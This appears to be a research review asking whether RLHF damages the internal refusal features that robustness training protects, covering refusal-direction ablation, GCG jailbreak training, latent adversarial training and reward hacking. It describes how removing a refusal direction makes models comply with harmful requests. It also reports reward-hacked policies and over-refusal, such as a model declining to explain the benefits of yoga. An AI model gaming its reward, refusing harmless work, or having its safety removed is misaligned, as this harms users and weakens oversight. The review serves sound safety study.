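# Does RLHF damage the internal features that robustness training protects? Evidence and explanations

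## What RLHF optimises, what robustness training protects, and what the claim says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, train a second network to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. ChatGPT made the method famous, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with it or a close variant.

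Robustness training aims to make chat models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as one for help building a bomb. People have found many ways to do this by rewording or padding the request. To build this resistance, developers attack the model themselves, through its prompts or its internal activations, and train it to keep behaving safely.

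A model may go through both RLHF and robustness training. The claim is that RLHF damages internal features the model needs to behave safely under attack. This is a stronger claim than "models become easier to jailbreak after RLHF" because it includes a cause inside the network.

### The objective of RLHF

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The fine-tuned model then produces two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that gives each answer a single number. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top.

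The data hold choices and no scores, so some assumption has to connect the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Fitting the reward model amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which gives the loss

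$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The developers then train the language model against this reward model. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the system under training, the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The policy answers prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective is

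$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\bar r_\theta(x) - \beta\, K_\theta(x)\Big], \qquad \bar r_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x,y), \qquad K_\theta(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term, $\bar r_\theta(x)$, is the average reward of the policy's answers to a prompt. The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they match. Here it compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. In practice, the software computes the penalty for each answer as $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models. If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under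 the reference model, the penalty lowers its reward by about $2.3\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If the penalty is too weak, over-optimisation follows, and the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of models that learn to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them.

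The strength of the divergence penalty varies a great deal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they said it might be unnecessary.

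The formula has no term for what happens inside the network. The penalty measures changes in output on the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so a model could in principle rearrange its internal features a good deal and incur only a very small penalty. The formula also averages over those prompts, while an attacker looks for a single prompt that works. If nothing like that prompt appears in $\mathcal{D}$, neither the reward nor the penalty directly applies to it. It is therefore unsurprising that *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) listed jailbreaks among the problems that RLHF had left unsolved.

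Much of the evidence on the claim comes from variants of this pipeline that use a different algorithm, a different source of reward, or both. *DeepSeekMath* introduced one of these variants, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with the older standard.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is that standard. It trains an extra value model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and credits an answer for beating the estimate.
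- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model and compares each answer with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops both the reward model and the sampling. It works from the stored comparisons and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for each.
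- RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) changes where the reward comes from. A check, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct, takes the place of the reward model.

Few recent models were tuned with RLHF alone. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern, went through the three steps above. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million fine-tuning examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. The last stage of DeepSeek R1 mixed verifiable rewards with general preference reward models. Comparing a finished chat model with its untuned base version therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages, of which RLHF is only one.

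### Features and how researchers find them

A standard transformer language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The activations at a given layer are the model's representation of the input at that point. Researchers widely suppose that properties of the input, such as language, sentiment or harmfulness, correspond to directions in the space of activations. Here, a feature means one such direction or a small set of them.

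The refusal direction is the feature that matters most for the claim. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). To find it, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the instruction, averaged them for each group, and subtracted one average from the other.

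In a toy example with two numbers per activation, suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two harmless prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The harmful prompts score 6.2 and 6.6 along this direction, and the harmless ones score 1.6 and 1.2.

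To find out whether the direction controls anything, the experimenters intervene on it. Ablation removes the component of an activation that lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

In the toy case, ablation turns (5, 4) into (1.28, −0.96), which has no component along $\hat r$. For the real models, Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions and kept the one that turned refusal on and off most cleanly. Ablating it at every layer and token position made the models comply with harmful requests they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

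The same arithmetic can be used to measure drift, the change in a feature between two points in training. If further training changed the toy model's difference to (4, 3), the new unit vector would be (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with the old one would be 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

Such numbers are hard to compare across papers because the methods differ. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) averages over 450 prompts of each kind and adds a system prompt. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, discard any direction whose removal noticeably disturbs the answers to safe prompts. They also point out that the difference of means can mix several things. When a prompt is harmful, the model recognises the harm and is also about to refuse. The difference of means picks up both, so a change in that vector during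 training could come from either.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the model's activations. In the toy case, a probe could project each activation onto $\hat r$ and classify everything above 4 as harmful. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, tracked such probes through the training of OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints, and found scores of about 0.9 or more at the earliest checkpoints. A network that has barely begun to train can hardly have a policy on harmful requests, so the probes were presumably picking up differences in vocabulary.

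A sparse autoencoder looks for many features at once, without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a separate network that re-expresses an activation $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries are active, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

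where $\sigma$ is now a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ counts as one feature. The smallest autoencoder in their study has about 65,000 of them, and blocking jailbreaks effectively often meant adjusting tens or hundreds. That sits a little awkwardly beside the picture of a single refusal direction. The two methods may be cutting up the same thing differently, but "the features behind safe behaviour" can mean one vector in one study and a long list in the next.

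### Two designs for robustness training

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them. It trains a model on adversarial prompts that are updated as the model changes. The prompts are generated by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that alters a prompt's tokens step by step until the model gives high probability to a target string, typically the opening of a compliant answer. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on one A100 processor, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time. At each iteration, it draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five GCG steps on them against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

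The update combines three losses. For an attack prompt $x$ with target string $t$, and with $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ as the probability that the model gives to that string,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\mathrm{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The away loss makes the model less likely to produce the harmful string, and the toward loss trains it to give a fixed refusal. The third loss comes from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations and is meant to keep the model useful.

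Latent adversarial training leaves the prompt alone and disturbs the activations. Split the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into an answer. An adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ of limited size to the activations, choosing it to do the most damage, and training makes the model give the desired answer $y$ regardless:

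$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

This is the untargeted version, in which any departure from the desired answer serves the adversary. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) develops a targeted version, in which the adversary steers towards a particular harmful answer $\tilde y_i$. The inner problem becomes $\min_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i), \tilde y_i)$. The adversary perturbs the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own size limit, and only at the prompt tokens. The rationale is that many different jailbreaks may work by pushing the activations in similar ways, so training against that push could protect against attacks nobody has written yet.

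Both designs specify an output, either a refusal or a safe answer, but not which internal features the trained model should use to produce it. Researchers have therefore had to examine those features after training.

Lan and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B with R2D2 and examined it at five points. Refusal stayed close to one-dimensional throughout, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) near 1.24, but the direction that best controlled it was in a late layer up to step 100 and in an early layer afterwards. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 2 7B chat. In the version given latent adversarial training, the two leading directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the ordinary chat model.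 The researchers had expected the disturbances used in training to spread refusal over more directions instead of concentrating it.

A robustly trained model may therefore still depend on very few directions to refuse requests. When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model still refused 17% of harmful requests and the ordinary one 20%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In this test, the extra training did not protect the direction itself. These are single studies of single 7-billion-parameter models, and neither put a robustly trained model through RLHF afterwards. They still make the claim plausible, because refusal that depends on so few directions would be vulnerable if later training disturbed them.

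The attack success rate is a behavioural measure, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. *HarmBench* uses a trained classifier to judge the answers, and counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even when the answer is wrong, for example because the malicious code would not run. The rate also depends on the choice of attacks. Lan and colleagues got a rate of 0.250 when they attacked the last R2D2 checkpoint with stored prompts, and 0.613 when they used new prompts generated against that checkpoint.

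Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert recalls that when a user wanted to kill all Python processes on a server, Claude 2.1 apologised and declined to recommend harming processes. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses wholly or in part. One of its test sets is XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain alarming words. An attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model can reach zero by refusing everything. In Lan and colleagues' early R2D2 checkpoints, no stored attack succeeded, but the model also refused every safe prompt in XSTest.

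### Three meanings of robustness

"Robustness" is a confusing term in this literature because researchers apply it to the reward model, to the policy under attack, and to the policy under further training.

The standard example of confusion about the claim is Bai and colleagues' statement that "RLHF becomes gradually less robust at higher PM scores". The finding concerns the preference model (PM), their name for the reward model, although it looks like an early statement of the claim. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. Then they trained policies against one of the two and scored the answers with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the model it was trained against.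 Larger preference models were more robust. Bai and colleagues did not regard the test as conclusive, since both preference models could share the same weaknesses. They did not try to jailbreak the policy in this experiment or examine its internal features.

In the same paper, adversarial prompts drew harmful answers far more easily from policies that Bai and colleagues trained only for helpfulness than from policies they trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both groups had been through RLHF, so the content of the preference data made a large difference. This result is more relevant to the claim than the famous sentence is, but it concerns behaviour, and more than one cause could explain it.

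Robustness can also mean that a behaviour survives further training. Sheshadri and colleagues test this by making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge and then measuring how easily new training brings it back. A model can do well on this kind of test and still be easy to jailbreak. Another model may keep refusing whatever the prompt, but stop refusing after a little fine-tuning.

The claim is about whether a model's resistance to adversarial prompts survives RLHF. The order of training matters, and Abbas and colleagues note that developers do safety fine-tuning both before and after RLHF. If RLHF comes last, it could weaken existing protection, and if it comes earlier, it could damage the internal features that later robustness training has to work with.

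### The claim in three links

Put step by step, the claim has three links:

1. Reward training changes certain internal features.
2. Resistance to adversarial prompts depends on those features.
3. Resistance falls because the features changed.

Testing whether reward training changes a feature requires computing its direction by the same method, on the same prompts, before and after training. It also requires a comparison model that had the same amount of training without the reward, since almost any training changes something in the model. Published checkpoints rarely allow this comparison. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the refusal direction through the released stages of OLMo. It finds a working direction after supervised fine-tuning that still points almost the same way after DPO and RLVR. As the paper acknowledges, the stages differ in data and training history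 as well as in method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

Showing that refusal depends on a feature requires intervening on that feature. A probe that detects harmfulness with high accuracy does not establish this dependence, as the OLMo probes showed. Ablation is better evidence because it tests whether refusal disappears when the feature's direction is removed. However, most ablation experiments use plain harmful requests, and the feature behind refusal of those requests may not be the one that remains effective under a jailbreak.

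The causal link is the hardest to establish, because a feature could move and resistance could fall in the same training run for unrelated reasons. Lan and colleagues found that refusal directions drifted further in their comparison model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, than in the R2D2 model, yet the R2D2 model was harder to attack at every checkpoint. So the amount of drift cannot by itself explain how robust a model is. A direct test would be to restore the old feature after reward training and see whether resistance returns, or to hold the feature in place during training and see whether resistance still falls. The test would also have to measure over-refusal, because when Lan and colleagues used the refusal direction to restore refusals in late R2D2 checkpoints, the model also refused more safe requests and became less useful on ordinary ones.

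## The view that reward optimisation damages the features themselves

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training that improves one ability can alter weights that another depends on. On this view, RLHF can damage safety-relevant features even if the reward doesn't favour unsafe answers. Refusal may share neurons with the skills that earn reward, or training that at first barely affects safety-relevant weights may later change them. Over-optimisation also produces detectable changes in the activations. Only the evidence on activations comes from RLHF itself. The rest comes from other kinds of fine-tuning and applies to RLHF by analogy.

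### Neurons that refusal shares with reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that strengthening models' reasoning made them comply with more harmful requests. They measured this with a misalignment rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an answer GPT-4.1 scored 3 or more on a five-point harm scale. When they switched on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-32B, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 12% to 43%, and its misalignment rate rose from 8% to 23%.

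The weights are the same in both modes, so the difference must come from the prompt and the reasoning text. With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty pair of reasoning tags. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues found attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that focus on this empty span as the model starts to answer a harmful request. With thinking on, one such head, in layer 10, attends to the word "assistant" instead. Removing these heads weakened the internal signal of refusal more than removing random heads did. The heads therefore support refusal, but the experiment does not link them to mathematical skill. The shift in attention persisted after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, although the activations then separated refusals from compliant answers less well.

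The better evidence of sharing comes from neurons in the MLP blocks, the feed-forward part of each layer. Yan and colleagues paired each harmful request with a lightly edited version that models reliably refuse. For each pair, they found the neurons whose activation rose most from the original to the edited version, then kept the neurons that appeared in every pair. Setting these neurons to zero raised the misalignment rate by 13.26 percentage points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19 points. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut accuracy on mathematics by 18.19 points, against 7.32 for the random ones. So refusing and calculating seem to depend on some of the same neurons. However, these neurons could matter for most tasks, which a comparison with mathematics alone cannot rule out.

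The researchers fine-tuned eight models on worked mathematical solutions using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training on school word problems raised the misalignment rate by about 5 points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.4 points in OLMoE-7x1B to a rise of 14 points in Mixtral-8x7B. Training on a control dataset with the same kind of questions, in which the models only had to copy text, made almost no difference, so the wording of the problems did not cause the rise.

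The style of reasoning in the training solutions strongly affected misalignment. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite the solutions, either to add shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, or to remove them. Among the four dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), training with shortcuts raised the misalignment rate by 12.85 points on average, while training without them lowered it by 2.94. This is hard to explain simply as competition for neurons, because if learning mathematics crowded out safety, careful solutions should also have raised the misalignment rate.

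Their measure of overlap, reciprocal activation shift (RAS), combines the average shrinkage of a group of neurons' activations on harmful requests, $\delta^-_{\mathrm{safe}}$, with the average growth on mathematics, $\delta^+_{\mathrm{math}}$.

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta^-_{\mathrm{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\mathrm{math}}}{\delta^-_{\mathrm{safe}} + \delta^+_{\mathrm{math}}}$$

This is a harmonic mean, so it is high only when both changes are large. Values of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.3, and the mean is zero if either value is zero. Over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, RAS in the safety neurons had a correlation of 0.89 with the change in misalignment. The correlation averaged 0.65 over the four dense models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons and 0.23 for the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models.

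Of the score's two halves, growth on mathematics alone had an average correlation of 0.54 with misalignment, while shrinkage on harmful requests alone had one of 0.08. In Qwen3-4B, where RAS did best, the correlation for shrinkage was negative. If the models became less safe because they lost safety activations, one would expect shrinkage to predict misalignment by itself.

The study did not measure adversarial robustness. It used plain harmful requests, including some from *HarmBench*. The closest it came to an attack was inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning that committed the model to a shortcut, which raised misalignment by roughly 10 points without any training. The fine-tuning did not use a reward either. RLVR also strengthens mathematical reasoning, but a reward for correct answers might encourage shortcuts or remove them, and these experiments cannot show which.

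### How curvature can bend training towards safety

Shared parts would matter less if training could avoid changing them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason, based on weights rather than activations, why training may still change them even when the first updates don't affect safety.

Suppose that a model with weights $\theta^*$ already answers safety-relevant prompts exactly as it should. Any change in those answers is then a loss, and the paper measures this alignment loss, $\Delta u$, by the KL divergence between the old answers and the new. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$,

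$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the answers change as the weights move in each direction. The first-order term is zero because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, before the weights change.

If only $d$ directions out of $n$ are sensitive, a random update has on average a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length in them. With 100 sensitive directions and three billion weights, that fraction is one in 30 million. Fine-tuning on harmless data is often much less safe than this estimate implies. The paper cites experiments in which fewer than 100 steps on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals. According to the paper, this happens because training updates are not random and their direction changes during training.

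Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then after time $t$

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction. The second is the acceleration, which depends on $\nabla g$, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Even when $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $(\nabla g)g$ can have one.

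A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $s$, illustrates this. Only $s$ affects safety, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a - 0.2\,as$. At $a = s = 0$, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step raises $a$ but doesn't change $s$. Once $a$ is positive, raising $s$ also lowers the loss because of the product term. The safety weight then grows as roughly $0.1t^2$, reaching 0.1 at $t=1$ and 0.4 at $t=2$. If the Fisher curvature along $s$ is 100, the alignment loss is $50s^2$, which rises 16-fold from 0.5 at $t=1$ to 8 at $t=2$.

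The general result needs three conditions, which together make up the paper's Alignment Instability Condition. $P$ denotes projection onto the sensitive directions.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few directions carry nearly all the curvature. Each of them has a Fisher eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first update almost misses those directions, so that $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
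- **Curvature coupling:** the acceleration points into them with at least a certain strength, $\|F^{1/2}P(\nabla g)g\| \ge \gamma$.

Under these conditions, the paper proves that the drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

It also proves that the alignment loss is at least half the square of this drift, apart from an error that scales with the cube of the total change in the weights. When the drift grows as $t^2$, this bound grows as $t^4$. If the first update overlaps substantially with the sensitive directions, the loss instead grows as $t^2$. A fourth-power curve stays flat for longer than a quadratic one and then climbs steeply, so a model could look stable for a while and then seem to fail suddenly.

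The "law" gives a lower bound on damage only early in training. The term $\varepsilon t$ outweighs the curvature term until $t$ reaches about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. At very short times, $t^3$ is also larger than $t^4$, so the fourth-power term dominates only if the cubic error is small. The paper calls the degradation inevitable, but this holds only for a model and a task that meet the conditions.

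The experiments did not test the fourth-power law or measure the curvature coupling, which would have required too much computation. They first tested whether sensitivity is low-rank, using gradients from 100 safe answers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated in each module. Some of that concentration may come from the sample size, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

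The other experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and used an overlap score to measure how far each finished weight change extended into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 ordinary instructions that raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries and mathematics. The overlap score is also a first-order measure, and it doesn't show whether the weights reached the sensitive directions by a straight or a curved path.

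*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives some outside support for the idea that curvature matters, though it did not test safety. It fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, then resumed training on pre-training data and split each step's change in the fine-tuning loss into first-order and second-order parts. The second-order part mattered more when the earlier training had used a higher proportion of fine-tuning data.

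The theory isn't specific to rewards. One could apply it to RLHF by treating the negative of the RLHF objective as the fine-tuning loss, though real RLHF takes noisy steps estimated from the policy's own answers, which change as it trains. The KL penalty might slow the drift, but only in directions that affect answers to the training prompts. The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* measured harmful answers to 520 plain requests and involved no reinforcement learning or jailbreaks.

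### Internal signs of over-optimisation

Researchers who study over-optimisation, often under the name of reward hacking, have looked at activations during RLHF itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a hidden state as its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss of layer $\ell$ is the energy going in minus the energy coming out:

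$$\Delta E_\ell(x) = \|h^{\mathrm{in}}_\ell(x)\|_1 - \|h^{\mathrm{out}}_\ell(x)\|_1$$

A layer that turns (3, −1, 2) into (1, −2, 1) has an energy loss of 2, because the absolute values sum to 6 in the input and 4 in the output. The energy loss of a full response is the average over its tokens.

In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the energy loss of the final layer rose gradually during PPO training, mainly because the layer's output shrank. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 classify responses as hacked or normal, and its labels matched human judgement more than 95% of the time. Energy loss was generally higher after RLHF than before, and it increased more in the hacked responses. This pattern was most consistent across models and datasets in the final layer. Responses with excessive energy loss also depended less on the preceding conversation.

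The theory they offer for this link is weaker than the observation. They prove an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt and response, a measure of how much the response depends on the prompt:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell(X) + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

The offset $\alpha_\ell$ is the average output energy minus the average input energy, which is the average energy loss with its sign reversed. The expectation is therefore the variance of the energy loss across prompts. If the loss rose by the same amount on every prompt, this bound would not change. Another theorem in the paper bounds relevance by the norm of the final output, and that bound fits the measurements better.

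Their remedy, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\hat r(y \mid x) = r(y \mid x) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\mathrm{SFT}}_{\mathrm{final}}(x) - \Delta E^{\mathrm{RLHF}}_{\mathrm{final}}(x)\big|$$

The first energy loss in the penalty comes from the supervised fine-tuned model, the second comes from the policy, and $\eta$ sets the penalty's strength. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to those of plain PPO in 76% of comparisons and preferred PPO's in 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 59% and 11%. With Mistral 7B on harmlessness prompts, EPPO did only slightly better than PPO with a KL penalty, winning 36% of comparisons and losing 34%.

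EPPO also reduced hacking, which suggests that energy loss contributes to it. But the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and other constraints that do this can have a similar effect. PPO with a KL penalty reduced hacking too, although Miao and colleagues found that it limited the gains from training.

They compared the quality of responses and did not report jailbreak tests. It is unclear whether such tests would show more or less vulnerability, because one of the hacks they describe is excessive caution. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a reward model had learned to favour apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. A policy that apologises in response to every request might well have a low attack success rate, along with severe over-refusal.

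Huang and colleagues compared the hidden states of hacked and normal responses directly. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight hacked and eight normal ones, ran them through Llama 3 8B, and averaged the last layer's hidden states over tokens. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two kinds. To use this difference, they gave the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input and kept training it, and its accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

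The gap in similarity is weak evidence of damage, because the hacked and normal responses are different texts. Any competent language model would represent a string of apologies differently from a useful answer. A separate comparison avoids this problem by running the same response through the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 of training. The hidden states still differed, so training had changed how the model represented the same text. Huang and colleagues did not test robustness to attack, so it is unclear whether the change affected anything related to safety.

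### Changed activations and lost features

However, activations can change a great deal while the feature stays usable. Suppose training rotates every activation in a layer by 16 degrees and the later layers adjust to match. The refusal direction would rotate too, but the model would refuse exactly as before. Shrinkage can also be harmless. Llama-type models rescale the last layer's output before choosing a token, so if that output were only smaller, the answer would be the same.

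Yan and colleagues' own probe results partly support the reply. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B's refusals became less reliable and its signals for refusing and complying overlapped, but harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable in its activations.

The best evidence that a safety feature can disappear comes from guard models, which are classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of other systems. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* fine-tuned three of them on entirely benign data and tracked the boundary between harmful and harmless inputs in each layer. In one, Granite Guardian, the refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%. Centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale, also fell to zero, so a rotation like the one above cannot explain the result. But the cause was ordinary specialisation rather than reward training, and a guard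 model has a much narrower job than a chat model.

For language models more generally, other studies of curvature provide evidence against the damage view. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also uses Fisher geometry, and finds that benign fine-tuning leaves the internal safety representation in place while concentrating sensitivity in late MLP modules. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, and infers that safety behaviour has shifted to less influential parts of the weights. The fourth-power law can't be used to distinguish these accounts from the damage view, because it measures alignment loss from the model's answers, which would change in the same way whether the model had lost the feature or had merely stopped acting on it.

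## The view that the features survive but lose their hold on the output

A model may stop refusing a harmful request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. On this view, further training leaves the safety-relevant features in place but changes how much the output depends on them.

A toy example shows how this differs from damage to the feature itself. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score $s = ah - c$ is positive, where $h$ is the strength of the harmfulness feature, $a$ is the weight that later layers give it, and $c$ is the push towards answering from everything else. With $h = 3$, $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, the score is 2 and the model refuses. Damage to the feature could lower $h$ to 0.5 and the score to −0.5. Training could instead leave $h$ at 3 and either cut $a$ to 0.3, for a score of −0.1, or raise $c$ to 4, for a score of −1. In either case, restoring the changed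 value would make the model refuse again.

### Toxic features after DPO

Early support for this view came from work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, less toxic. They treated each MLP block as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

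The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Lee and colleagues used a probe for toxic comments to find value vectors that promote swear words and insults. They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

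The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons fired less. To check this, the researchers multiplied only seven of the key vectors by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

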